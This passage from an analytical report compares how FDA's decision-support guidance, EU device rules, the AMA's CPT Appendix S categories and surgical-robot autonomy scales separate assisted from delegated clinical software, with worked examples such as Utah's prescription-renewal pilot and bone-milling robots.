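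The table applies both versions to variations on the program, assuming that the oncologist can review the basis for its advice.

| What the program does | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lists the approved drugs for the patient's cancer | Exempt | Exempt |
| Names one drug when several are appropriate | Device | Device |
| Names one drug when only one is appropriate | Device | Device on FDA's reading, but FDA does not intend to enforce the rules |
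| Says that the patient fits one drug's approved use | No matching example | Exempt |
| Analyses the biopsy image itself and lists drugs | Device | Device |

The original program's position therefore improves, but how much depends on the patient's other options and on the wording of the program's output. The improvement comes from a change in FDA's interpretation, not in the program or the statute. Under both interpretations, the oncologist decides on the treatment and the program only assists.

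A developer could also get a more favourable classification by rewording the text on the screen. "Give drug X" and "This patient meets the approved criteria for drug X" could come from the same calculation. A busy oncologist might respond to both in the same way, which would make the classification based on the second wording less valid than it looked.

### What "time-critical" leaves open

In 2022, FDA treated software for time-critical decisions as failing both the support criterion and the review criterion. It reasoned that urgency increases automation bias and leaves the clinician too little time to review the advice. Some critics objected that the statute doesn't mention urgency.

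In January 2026, FDA moved its discussion of urgency and of the "level of software automation" from the support criterion to the review criterion. It left some of the old wording under the support criterion, which the National Law Review suspected was an oversight. The reissue of 29 January removed that wording. Until then, readers could have reached different conclusions about which criterion an urgent program failed, though the program was a device either way.

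Urgency fits better under the review criterion, because a clinician who has no time cannot review the software's advice. FDA now tolerates single recommendations only from software that meets the other criteria, so the move also prevents urgent programs that give one answer from benefiting. A sepsis alarm, which warns staff of a life-threatening response to infection, is a device in both versions.

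FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical", so assessors have to work from examples. The National Law Review had already noted this omission in the 2022 guidance.

| Function in the 2026 guidance | FDA's treatment |
|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Does not intend to enforce |
| Predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours | Device |
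| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Does not intend to enforce |
| Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action | Device |
| Recommends care for chronic low back pain | Does not intend to enforce |
| Recommends care for acute back pain after an injury | Device |
| Suggests intravenous fluids from a hospital patient's daily blood tests | Exempt if it meets the review criterion |
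| Flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes the heart drug digoxin | Exempt if it meets the review criterion |

The examples leave a wide gap between 24 hours and 90 days. A program that predicts a heart attack within the next week might or might not need review. Gonzalez and Newberger also complain that FDA doesn't say which prediction period would avoid review.

A larger difficulty is that the period a program's prediction covers differs from the time a clinician has to check the prediction. A family doctor might see a ten-year risk score during a ten-minute appointment and have two minutes to consider it. A hospital team that receives a 24-hour prediction might have an hour. If the concern is time to review, the ten-year score is the more urgent case, but an assessor who goes by the prediction period would judge the 24-hour prediction more urgent.

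The fluid and potassium examples show that a decision may be needed fairly soon without being time-critical. A patient in hospital may need fluids that day, and a doctor prescribing digoxin wants to know about low potassium before the patient takes the drug. FDA could reasonably reply that neither case is an emergency, but the test would then depend on the danger of delay as well as the time available, and FDA doesn't say how to combine them.

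FDA says even less about the level of automation. It considers the level when deciding whether a clinician can review the advice independently, but provides no scale or threshold. An assessor could use Sheridan and Verplank's ladder, the SESAR scales or personal judgement.

### What the clinician must be able to see

Whether software meets the review criterion depends mostly on the information provided with it. FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify the intended user and patients, list the information the program needs, explain in plain language how the maker developed and tested the algorithm, and give the relevant facts about the individual patient, noting any missing data. Makers can use another approach if it lets the professional review the basis for the advice.

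In the 2022 version of this list, FDA asked for a summary of the program's logic or methods, even for proprietary software. Gonzalez and Newberger describe the requirements as "virtually impossible to meet". In the 2026 version, FDA asks for a summary of the "general approach", at a level of detail that suits the user. It warns against information overload and tells makers to put the facts most important to the decision first.

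The change helps makers keep trade secrets, but it may also help clinicians, because a doctor is more likely to read three relevant facts than thirty pages. But a short explanation could make advice seem better founded without helping the doctor find a mistake. A program might correctly list the patient's age, diagnosis and kidney function as the facts it used, and still give the wrong advice based on them.

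In two of FDA's examples, whether the software is a device depends on what it discloses. Both programs search a database of clinical studies and rank approved treatments for a patient, one for cancer and the other for depression. The cancer program is not a device because it gives the doctor the full study reports, explains the ranking and identifies the studies that best match the patient. The depression program is a device because it omits the full reports and doesn't identify the best matches.

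The maker of the depression program could presumably make it exempt by adding the missing material, without changing any recommendations. The two versions would resemble Cars A and B under J3016, where a different manual changes only the driver's duty, but here the added material would give the doctor something to check.

An assessor also has to judge the software together with its intended user. FDA counts physicians, nurses, pharmacists, social workers and technologists among health professionals, and it expects the intended user to have enough time and training to understand the basis for the advice. A specialist might be able to assess a set of cancer trials that a nurse outside the field could not. A maker can therefore change the result by naming a different intended user.

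It is also unclear what reviewing the "basis" of advice requires when a program uses machine learning. A doctor might examine the patient, read the guideline and reach the same diagnosis without knowing how the model reached it. That doctor has checked the conclusion independently but hasn't reviewed the model's basis for it. Another doctor might study the model's training data and published accuracy and still be unable to tell whether it is right about this patient. The statutory test is whether a clinician can review the basis, but the first doctor seems better placed to catch an error.

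FDA presented the revision as part of its work on AI but barely mentions AI in it, beyond listing "AI/ML techniques" among the methods a maker might describe. Covington says this leaves developers uncertain about products such as medical chatbots for clinicians.

### Europe's test of purpose and consequence

European law also starts from declared purpose rather than technique or code. According to Khan and Saeed's *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), the same general AI model may face only transparency duties when a hospital uses it for administration, but become regulated device software when it produces clinical advice about a particular patient.

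Rule 11 of the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation sets the risk class of software that is a medical device. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is normally in class IIa. It is in class IIb if the decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. The chemotherapy program would fall under this rule whether it named one drug or several, even if a doctor could review its advice.

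European guidance on the rule also distinguishes software that informs a decision from software that drives one. Software informs a decision if it adds to what the doctor knows, and drives it if its output guides the next test or treatment. The distinction comes from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators. FDA used it in a 2019 draft but dropped it in 2022 (Ropes & Gray, *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device?*, 2022).

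The distinction between informing and driving a decision is closer to that between assistance and delegation than FDA's criteria are, but it is not the same, because software can drive a decision while a doctor approves every step. It is also hard to tell from a description of the software which it does, since the same list of drugs informs an oncologist who compares them and drives the decision of one who always takes the first. Under the wording of Rule 11, the chemotherapy program could be in class III, because a wrong drug can kill, but an assessor who decides that it only informs the oncologist might choose a lower class.

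Europe and the United States classify at least one common function in opposite ways because their laws apply different tests to it. FDA treats warnings about drug interactions as exempt if the clinician can review their basis. In 2017, in a case brought by Philips France and the trade association Snitem, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions, contraindications and excessive doses.

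The US and the EU also use a clinician's oversight for different purposes. In the US, enabling review helps a maker avoid device regulation. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices with AI. Khan and Saeed explain that clinicians must be able to understand, question, override or suspend what such a system does. A maker in the EU therefore has to provide the means of review and still submit to regulation. This seems safer if clinicians often fail to use those means, but expensive if they usually use them.

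Khan and Saeed propose a procedure for classifying medical AI under the overlapping European laws, with written records that others can inspect. They illustrate it with invented cases and leave testing its consistency with expert panels to future work. Like FDA's examples, the procedure can help assessors decide what to consider, but it doesn't show how often they would agree. The reasons to expect disagreement in this field are the undefined terms and the conflicting classifications of the chemotherapy program and the drug-interaction warnings, but these don't show how often assessors would disagree.

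### Whether clinicians review the advice

In both versions of its guidance, FDA supports its reasoning about automation bias with only one source on the subject, a 2004 aerospace conference paper by M.L. Cummings on decision support in time-critical systems. The paper is relevant to responding to a sepsis alarm, but less relevant to an oncologist's choice of drug when there is a week to decide.

FDA has also changed its position without citing new evidence. In 2022, it argued that giving a single answer makes automation bias more likely. In 2026, it dropped that argument and the strict rule on single recommendations, but kept its argument about urgency. The old rule may have been impractical, since adding four bad options to a sensible one doesn't help a doctor, but dropping it doesn't make doctors more likely to question a single answer.

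How often doctors accept software's advice doesn't show whether they review it. Suppose a program gives 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. A perfect reviewer rejects those 50 and accepts 950. A doctor who rejects 50 at random also accepts 950, but catches only two or three of the mistakes. Both have an acceptance rate of 95%, so a hospital that monitored only this rate would consider them equally careful.

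A useful experiment therefore has to include advice that the researchers know is wrong, and compare doctors who receive it with doctors who receive correct advice or none. Random assignment matters because doctors who choose to use a program may differ from those who don't. To test the review criterion, some doctors would also need to see the basis for the advice while others saw only the conclusion. If both groups accepted the same mistakes, the disclosures would do little to protect patients, even though they made the software exempt.

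FDA comes closest to asking for such evidence when it says that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their software meets the review criterion. A usability test can show whether clinicians find and understand the explanation. It is less likely to show what they do on a busy night shift, because participants know they are being watched and have usually set aside time for the test.

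Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that health care provider groups are lobbying FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The groups have an interest in avoiding liability. Their argument also concerns regulated devices, and judging a product is different from judging its advice about one patient.

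Even so, their argument raises a doubt about the review criterion. FDA wants clinicians to be able to assess whether a program's data represent their own patients and whether its maker kept the development and validation data separate. If providers are right that they can't answer such questions about a product well, the review that justifies the exemption may be weaker than the criteria imply.

### General language models and the next guidance

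Declared purpose is hardest to apply to general language models, which can write a letter, summarize a chart and suggest a diagnosis in the same conversation. Weissman and colleagues studied device-like output from these models in 2025. If a maker says that its model isn't for medical decisions, an assessor who relied on that statement would find no medical purpose. But an assessor who judged the model's output might find that it recommended a specific treatment in an emergency, which would fail both the support and the review criteria.

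In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which is not guidance and changes no rules. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two scales for judging risk. One measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output. The other measures what the device does, from giving information to acting autonomously, and distinguishes functions that a clinician continuously supervises from those that act alone.

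The activity scale matches the boundary between assisted and delegated operation much more closely than the four criteria do. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) gives a health risk score as an example near the informational end, and prescribing medication or starting a set of clinical orders as examples at the autonomous end. A scale of this kind could distinguish the chest X-ray products, whose drafts a radiologist reviews, from a product that sent its reports straight to patients, whereas the four criteria classify both as devices.

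The scale would still need a rule for conversations. A patient might begin by asking what a blood test measures and end by asking whether to stop taking a drug, so a device could move from giving information to directing action without a change of mode. FDA is considering whether to assess risk over realistic conversations, and whether telling patients to talk to their doctor makes the advice less directive. Assessors who saw only the first few exchanges could place the device lower on the scale than those who read to the end.

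Comments on the paper closed on 19 October 2026. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that FDA received hundreds. Rick Abramson, who directs the agency's Digital Health Center of Excellence, has said that the agency aims to issue formal guidance on generative AI in general and on narrower topics. Until it does, a language model that advises clinicians has to meet the same four criteria as a program that matches a diagnosis to a printed guideline.

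## The American Medical Association's three categories of clinical AI

The FDA decides whether medical software may be sold as a device, but an American clinic also needs a billing code to be paid for using it. The usual source is Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), a set of more than 11,000 codes that the American Medical Association (AMA) maintains and that public and private insurers use to track and pay for services. Since January 2022, Appendix S of the code set has classified clinical software as assistive, augmentative or autonomous. These categories give applicants and reviewers common terms for describing a service, but they don't clear a product for sale or set a fee.

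CPT codes traditionally described what physicians do. *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines* (Frank, Jarrin and colleagues, 2022) explains that the working group behind Appendix S wanted codes that separate the machine's contribution from the clinician's, so that payment could reflect both. The paper also notes that complicated output can increase a physician's work instead of reducing it.

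### Detecting, analysing and concluding

The American Medical Association's *Appendix S* (2025), in the 2025 edition of the CPT code set, uses the original approach of classifying a service by the work the machine performs for the clinician. In May 2026, the panel that approves CPT codes accepted a revision, published as the association's *CPT Appendix S*, which classifies software by its outputs and their role in care.

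| Category | Original: what the machine does | Revision: what the software produces | Example in the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Detects relevant data without analysing it or drawing conclusions | Relevant data, with no derived parameter, interpretation or conclusion | Assessing an electrocardiogram (ECG) for risk of heart dysfunction |
| Augmentative | Analyses or quantifies data to give clinically meaningful output | A new quantity or category, such as a risk score, with no independent conclusion | Estimating blood flow in the coronary arteries |
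| Autonomous | Interprets data and reaches conclusions without a clinician's concurrent involvement | An independent interpretation that diagnoses, recommends or starts treatment | Retinal imaging that software interprets |

The AMA divides only the autonomous category further, into three levels.

| Level | What the software does | What the clinician must do |
|---|---|---|
| I | Offers a diagnosis or recommends treatment | Act to implement it |
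| II | Prepares to act, and gives a chance to stop it | Act in time to prevent it |
| III | Starts treatment and continues | Act to stop it |

For treatment, delegation begins at Level II, where the clinician can veto an intervention but no longer has to approve it. The monitoring test usually gives the same result, since an alert can reach a clinician who is busy with something else. The result can differ when the time to object is very short, which the AMA doesn't rule out, as it asks only for a "reasonable opportunity". Level III is delegated under either test, since the clinician typically reviews performance over several interventions.

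Interpretation is a separate task from treatment, and it is delegated earlier, at the step from augmentative to autonomous. A Level I autonomous program reads the image without a clinician, but a clinician decides what to do about the result. The term "autonomous" can therefore describe a system that only assists with treatment.

The original levels were less clear. The AMA wrote that a Level II system "may require" a clinician's action to implement its decision, so some Level II systems would wait for approval, as Level I systems do. Frank and colleagues also summarized the levels in a table in which software interprets at Level I, starts recommending at Level II and acts at Level III. A program that recommends a drug and then waits for approval would be Level II by that table but Level I by the appendix's wording. The revision resolves this by placing such recommendations at Level I.

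### From work to outputs

The American Medical Association's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* is only partly right to describe the scheme as output-based from the beginning. The original definition of augmentative software mentioned output, but the AMA said it based classification on the service and "the work performed by the machine".

The change matters most at the boundary between assistive and augmentative software. Under the original, an assessor had to decide whether the software analysed data, but any program that detects an abnormal heartbeat presumably does so. Under the American Medical Association's revision, the assessor looks for a "derived parameter", meaning a quantity or category such as an index, score or classification. For the software to count as augmentative, this parameter must differ in kind from the input and be more than a sum,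 average or measurement. The maker should also show that the parameter is equivalent to a metric already in clinical use or, if it is new, that it affects how clinicians manage patients.

This test is better, but the assistive and augmentative categories still overlap. The AMA says that assistive output may include phrases such as "risk for" and "likelihood of", but it also lists risk scores as augmentative, so a program that reports an 82% risk of heart dysfunction seems to fit both categories. A maker without evidence about patient management would have a reason to present the result as a "risk for" statement, because the AMA doesn't set the same validation requirement for assistive software.

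Readers of the original could be especially confused, because the AMA gave "likelihood of pathophysiology" there as an example of an *autonomous* conclusion. The two uses are compatible if a clinician interprets the result in one case and not in the other, but then readers can't tell the category from the phrase alone.

### Why the AMA does not define AI

Both versions leave "AI" undefined because, according to the AMA, the term is neither sufficient nor necessary to describe the clinical use of any product or service. Frank, who helped develop the taxonomy, told AAPC that it was meant to cover expert systems as well as machine learning. Frank and colleagues give the example of magnetic resonance spectroscopy software, which makes data about metabolism understandable without relying on machine learning.

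This makes the scope much wider than that of EASA's levels, which apply only to systems with a machine learning model. A simple statistical formula and a neural network that produce the same risk score for the same purpose belong in the same category, so nobody has to decide which of them is AI.

The difficulty comes earlier, when an applicant has to decide whether to use Appendix S at all. The AMA says to consult it for applications that describe "AI-enabled" services. In Discoveries in Health Policy's *Appendix S from A to Z* (2026), Bruce Quinn, a physician and strategy consultant, gives the example of an applicant who ignores the appendix because they don't think their service is AI. Some members of the panel disagree, and others side with the applicant. The panel can't use the definitions to settle the disagreement.

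The AMA requires that the output be useful in diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. This excludes scheduling software but not devices such as the implanted defibrillator, which monitors the heart and delivers a shock without a doctor's approval. Quinn raises this case in *Can Appendix S Be Made into a Logic Flow Chart?* (Bruce Document Blog, 2026) and doubts that anyone would expect to find the device in a list of AI services, although its behaviour fits Level III well. One solution could be to classify the software's function without changing the code for the whole device, but the AMA's definitions do not state such a rule.

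### Who reads the retina

Clinics can screen for retinal damage from diabetes by photographing the back of the eye. If a clinician reads the photographs without software analysis, Appendix S does not apply. Software that marks suspicious spots for the clinician to examine is assistive under both versions. Software that grades the severity of the retinal disease for the clinician to interpret is augmentative under both versions, provided the grade is clinically meaningful.

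A message that the photograph is "suggestive of retinopathy" is harder to classify. Under the original version, one assessor could call this detection while another could call it analysis. The revision lists "suggestive of" among assistive phrases, but an assessor could also treat the result as a derived parameter because it is one of two categories, disease suspected or not suspected.

CPT code 92229 covers screening in which the software interprets the photographs itself. The panel first called this analysis "automated", then changed the word to "autonomous" in February 2022. Frank and colleagues explain that "automated" suggests an efficient workflow rather than clinical judgement. For example, a hospital's software might automatically calculate volumes from every chest scan, even though the calculation is useful for only some patients. In the revision, "automatically" refers only to how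 software gets from input to output, so an augmentative program can also run automatically.

The AMA originally listed code 92229 as autonomous without giving a level. Level I fits best because someone still has to act on the result. The revised table labels the code Level I, according to a review in Discoveries in Health Policy that the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 wrote at Quinn's request.

Even for 92229, the revised definitions allow an argument for a different category. The review points out that a result of "refer" or "do not refer" is a categorical classification, which the AMA lists as an augmentative output. It becomes autonomous if it is also an independent conclusion, and the clearest sign of independence is that no clinician interprets it. The same calculation could therefore be augmentative in a clinic where a doctor reads the photographs and autonomous in one where the software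 issues the report. The AMA's table settles the category for 92229, but not for future products with a two-way result.

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Prescription renewal tests the autonomous levels more directly. In October 2025, Utah signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic to try software that renews existing prescriptions. The Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state officials waived legal requirements that would have prevented this, and that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene.

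The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes how software renews prescriptions. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The software checks the prescription against pharmacy records, and the patient answers questions about side effects, allergies, other drugs and changes in health. The software can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a new one, change the treatment plan or handle controlled substances. If it finds a renewal appropriate, it sends the prescription to the pharmacy. It refers complicated cases to a physician.

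The agreement has three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000, a physician reviews every decision afterwards. After that, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* introduced the pilot as renewing prescriptions "without physician involvement", though it also mentioned the initial reviews. It put these at 250 for each class of medication, which would mean far more reviews than the agreement's 250 patients. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot, but the state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that a physician was still approving every renewal and that the next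 phase would begin only after the first had shown consistent safety. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported in October that every recommendation still needed a doctor's approval.

The board and the state were partly talking about different phases of the pilot. The board was worried about a later phase, when the agreement allows the software to authorize renewals independently, while the state described the phase then under way. J3016 would classify a prototype by its intended final design, so an assessor who borrowed that rule would label the pilot by its last phase. The revised Appendix S refers to the output's role in clinical care, which seems to favour the current phase, but the AMA doesn't say how to classify a service whose supervision will be reduced on a schedule.

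Neither version mentions prescription renewal, so the classifications below apply the definitions to the agreement.

| Arrangement | Original | Revision | Assisted or delegated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software marks spots, clinician reads the retina | Assistive | Assistive | Assisted |
| Software says "suggestive of retinopathy", clinician reads | Assistive or augmentative | Assistive or augmentative | Assisted |
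| Software reports the retinal result (92229) | Autonomous, probably Level I | Autonomous, Level I; the definitions alone also allow augmentative | Reading delegated, treatment assisted |
| Physician approves each renewal first | Autonomous, Level I | Autonomous, Level I | Assisted |
| Physician reviews every renewal afterwards | Autonomous, Level II or III | Autonomous, Level III, or II if someone can stop it first | Delegated |
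| Physician reviews a sample | Autonomous, Level III, or II if the pharmacist's check counts | The same | Delegated |

The second phase is the hardest to classify. Under the original, a physician's review of a renewal an hour later, with the power to cancel it, might count as the "opportunity for override" that Level II requires. In the revision, the AMA says the opportunity must come before implementation. If implementation means sending the prescription, this review is too late and the service is Level III. If it means giving the patient the drug, the review may still be in time.

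The pharmacist's role makes both later phases harder to classify. Under the agreement, Doctronic must tell pharmacists that a renewal came from AI, and pharmacists can refer it to a physician before handing over the drug. The AMA doesn't specify in its definition of Level II who must have the chance to stop an action. An assessor who counts the pharmacist could choose Level II even after physicians have moved to reviewing only a sample of renewals, while one who counts only the supervising physician would choose Level III.

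These questions will soon apply to a second product. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes a renewal service from August AI that will also move from review before a refill to review afterwards.

Utah has published some figures on agreement, but they concern decisions about patients, not the categorization of software. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Doctronic's software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The software escalated the other 28%, and physicians considered 31% of those escalations too cautious. If physicians would have renewed the drug in all the overcautious cases, they and the software agreed about 85% of the time, a kappa of about 0.61. The figure may be too high because the physicians were reviewing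 the software's decisions, so the two ratings were not independent.

### Quinn's prediction and his decision tree

Quinn set out his main objections in *Some Thoughts on the Revisions to AMA Appendix S for Software-Intensive Services* (Discoveries in Health Policy, 2026), a month before the panel accepted the revision. He argues that the three categories combine separate questions: whether software detects something, generates a parameter or interprets it; how far a physician is involved; and whether the machine starts an action. He would consider replacing the names with numbered types, because the everyday meanings of "assistive" and "augmentative" may mislead assessors.

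He also proposes asking four experts to decide independently which of 20 or 30 examples belong under Appendix S, and in which category. He expects kappa to be "distressingly low", but says that "we have no data".

Quinn suggested a decision tree whose first question is whether the software is augmentative. The assessor chooses between the other two categories only if the answer is no. A week later, he asked ChatGPT to write a fuller tree from a draft of the revision, and ChatGPT's tree put the autonomous category first.

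| Question | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Does the software itself reach a clinically meaningful interpretation or conclusion? | Autonomous; then choose the level by whether it recommends, acts after a chance to override, or acts until stopped |
| If not, does it derive a new quantity or category? | Augmentative, if the result is clinically meaningful |
| If not, does it only detect relevant data for a clinician to interpret? | Assistive |
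| If none of these fits | The definitions have a gap |

The order can affect the result. An assessor using Quinn's first tree might see that the retinal software produces a category, classify the software as augmentative and stop. With the second tree, the assessor would first notice that the software draws an independent conclusion and would classify it as autonomous. Someone who applied the AMA's whole definition of augmentative software, which excludes independent conclusions, should classify it as autonomous in either order. But people use a decision tree partly to avoid checking every definition in full, so checking for autonomous software first seems safer.

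The second tree also shows a gap between the assistive and augmentative categories. Software that derives a new score without evidence that it contributes to patient management would fail the test for augmentative software but do too much to be assistive.

ChatGPT applied the draft definitions to 12 codes and rated six as clean fits. In all six, either the code's own wording or the AMA's table of examples already gave the category. The other six classifications were less certain. One was for a liver test that generates its own report and needs no further professional interpretation. ChatGPT classified it as probably augmentative but noted a case for autonomous. One AI model's classification of 12 codes cannot measure agreement between reviewers, but the trial suggests that the definitions are less helpful when neither the code's wording nor the AMA's examples already give the category.

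Claude's later review of the final revision, in Discoveries in Health Policy, reduces Quinn's list of mixed questions to two: what kind of output the software produces, and what the clinician does with it. The answers usually point to the same category, but not always. For example, a simple alarm might adjust a treatment whenever a sensor reading crosses a threshold. It derives no new parameter, which suggests it is assistive, but it acts on the patient without approval, which suggests Level III. The review's other example, a system that calculates and delivers insulin doses, supports Quinn's criticism less well. Choosing a dose is arguably a conclusion about treatment, so that system fits Level III fairly well.

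### What the AMA has said in reply

The American Medical Association acknowledges, based on more than four years of feedback, that applicants and reviewers needed clearer boundaries, particularly between assistive and augmentative software. It hopes the revision will make the panel's reviews more consistent. It also reports that the panel has accepted 43 codes classified under the taxonomy, compared with one when the scheme was introduced. That shows the categories are useful for writing codes, but it doesn't show how often panel members would have agreed if they had worked separately, because the panel reaches one decision on each application.

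According to the American Medical Association, Frank has said that autonomous devices will remain under "the judgment of the prudent physician" deciding for an individual patient. This describes Level I well but is harder to reconcile with Level III, where the software has already acted for that patient and the physician may be judging its performance over many cases.

Quinn reports in Bruce Document Blog that AMA managers responded cautiously to his proposals for a test and a flow chart, saying at a webinar on 16 April 2026 that they might someday try sample codes or draw up a flow chart. Neither Frank and colleagues nor the AMA's account of the revision reports a test in which reviewers independently classified the same services. The 43 accepted codes would be a convenient sample for such a test, but the reviewers would need descriptions with the words "assistive", "augmentative" and "autonomous"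 removed.

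## Surgical robots given different autonomy levels

Surgical robots can carry out a plan on the patient, for example by milling bone, whereas clinical decision software only makes recommendations, such as a drug for an oncologist to prescribe. Published classifications of these robots' autonomy conflict, sometimes over the same machine. Much of the disagreement arises because some assessors consider whether the robot planned the cut, while others consider whether it made the cut.

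### Six levels and four functions

Surgery has no universal standard comparable to J3016, as *On Healthcare Robots* (2021) points out. Many researchers use versions of a scale that Yang and colleagues proposed in 2017. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022) says the idea came from the levels for autonomous vehicles. The table summarizes the version in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024).

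| Level | Who makes the plan | Who chooses it | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon, without a robot |
| 1, robot assistance | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon, with the robot's help |
| 2, task autonomy | Surgeon, who gives the robot the details of a preprogrammed task | Surgeon | Robot |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Robot, which proposes several strategies | Surgeon, who can revise them | Robot |
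| 4, high-level autonomy | Robot | Robot, if the surgeon approves | Robot |
| 5, full autonomy | Robot | Robot | Robot |

The robot begins to act on its own at Level 2, but the surgeon approves the plan up to Level 4. Under the monitoring test, the boundary also seems to fall between Levels 4 and 5, because Lee and colleagues still require the surgeon to supervise at Level 4, even though the robot should be able to finish without help. A passenger can sleep in a Level 4 car, so the same number means very different duties in driving and in surgery.

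The International Electrotechnical Commission took another approach in a 2017 technical report, IEC/TR 60601-4-1. Nagy and Haidegger say the report divides a machine's degree of autonomy into four functions: generating an option, selecting one, executing it and monitoring it. They present the six levels as a simplification of this scheme. Lee and colleagues use the same four verbs in their definitions, but criticize the report for focusing on technical measures and neglecting how surgeons and robots interact.

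The simplification assumes that robots acquire the functions in a fixed order, with execution at Level 2 and planning at Level 3. A robot that planned the operation but left all the cutting to the surgeon would not fit any level well. The four functions could describe it easily, but they don't produce the single number a regulator might want.

### Forty-nine robots

Lee and colleagues screened 37,981 records in FDA databases and identified 49 surgical robots with clearances since 2015. They placed 42 at Level 1, four at Level 2 and three at Level 3, and found none at Level 4 or 5. The table lists the seven above Level 1.

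| Robot | Level | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Senhance | 2 | Controls the camera automatically during keyhole surgery |
| CorPath GRX | 2 | Makes set movements that help a doctor steer instruments through blood vessels |
| AquaBeam | 2 | Removes prostate tissue with a waterjet |
| TMINI | 2 | Compensates for the surgeon's hand movements in a handheld bone tool |
| Mona Lisa 2.0 | 3 | Proposes a prostate biopsy plan and positions the needle guide |
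| TSolution One | 3 | Mills bone for knee and hip replacements |
| ARTAS iX | 3 | Tracks and harvests hair follicles for transplants |

One researcher, Audrey Lee, screened the records and identified the robots, using FDA summaries, device database pages, and manufacturers' and distributors' websites. She rechecked the database records on separate days. The article doesn't report who assigned the autonomy levels, whether anyone did so independently, or any measure of agreement.

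The choice of documents could affect the ratings. Lee and colleagues found three robots whose makers advertised machine learning features that did not appear in the robots' FDA summaries. An assessor who read only the summaries might therefore have judged these robots less autonomous than one who also read the makers' websites.

The boundary between Levels 1 and 2 is also debatable, as TMINI shows. The surgeon holds the tool, which follows a surgical plan and corrects for the surgeon's hand movements. Lee and colleagues' definition of Level 1 includes filtering out tremor and constraining the surgeon's motion, so an assessor could reasonably put TMINI there. *Glossary of Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery and Related Terms. First Edition*, a reference for dentists, separates the two levels by whether the operator's control is constant or discrete. By that test, TMINI looks more like Level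 1 because the tool never leaves the surgeon's hand.

### Who plans the cut in bone

TSolution One's software builds a three-dimensional model of the patient's joint from a CT scan. Once the surgeon has a plan for the implant, the surgical team registers the robot to the bone by matching the model to the bone's actual position. A robotic arm then mills the bone to fit the implant while the surgeon watches the cutting tool and a monitor. The surgeon also has a handheld control with a stop button.

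Lee and colleagues put the robot at Level 3 because, they say, it both generates the patient's operative plan and carries it out. The maker claims less in its own summary for a 2021 clearance, reproduced in Innolitics' *TSolution One Total Knee Application*. There, it says that the planning software "aids a surgeon in planning" where the implant goes, and that the robotic tool implements the plan "under the direction of the surgeon". A robot that only executes a surgeon's plan would seem to belong at Level 2.

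"Plan" may mean the choice of the implant's size and position, which the surgeon may make, or the instructions for the arm that the software produces from that choice. An assessor could therefore say that the surgeon generates the plan under the first meaning and that the robot does under the second. Level 3 robots should also monitor the operation constantly and update their strategies. TSolution One can recover its alignment if the bone moves, but it is not clear that this counts as updating a strategy.

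Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026) assign a higher level in *Surgery 4.0*, an article about the future of operating rooms. They write that active robots have milled bone autonomously for years, once a surgeon has validated the plan and registered the anatomy. They call this "a level-4 action on tissue" because the machine carries out the step that alters the tissue, even if it is following a program.

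That criterion separates Level 1 from the higher levels but not Level 2 from Level 4, because the robot does the cutting at both. Under Lee and colleagues' definitions, a Level 4 robot must also choose the best plan. Gumbs and colleagues don't claim that bone-milling robots do this. They apply the same reasoning to laser eye surgery, where the surgeon sets the parameters beforehand. They also describe the pacemaker and the implanted defibrillator as Level 5 "in all but name".

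By contrast, Lee and colleagues report that since 2015 the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices", to emphasize that cleared systems have no autonomy because they need the surgeon's direct and continuous control. FDA (2015), a workshop background paper, explains avoiding the term "surgical robots" on the grounds that a robot by definition has some autonomy. But the paper says it doesn't convey the agency's formal views.

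FDA probably did not mean the term "robotically-assisted device" to cover bone milling. FDA's *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* describes devices that a surgeon operates from a console through small incisions, and says that such a device "is not actually a robot because it cannot perform surgery without direct human control". FDA cleared TSolution One as a stereotaxic instrument instead. The legal definition of that category describes a frame for guiding probes into the nervous system, and the category does not help establish who controls the cutting.

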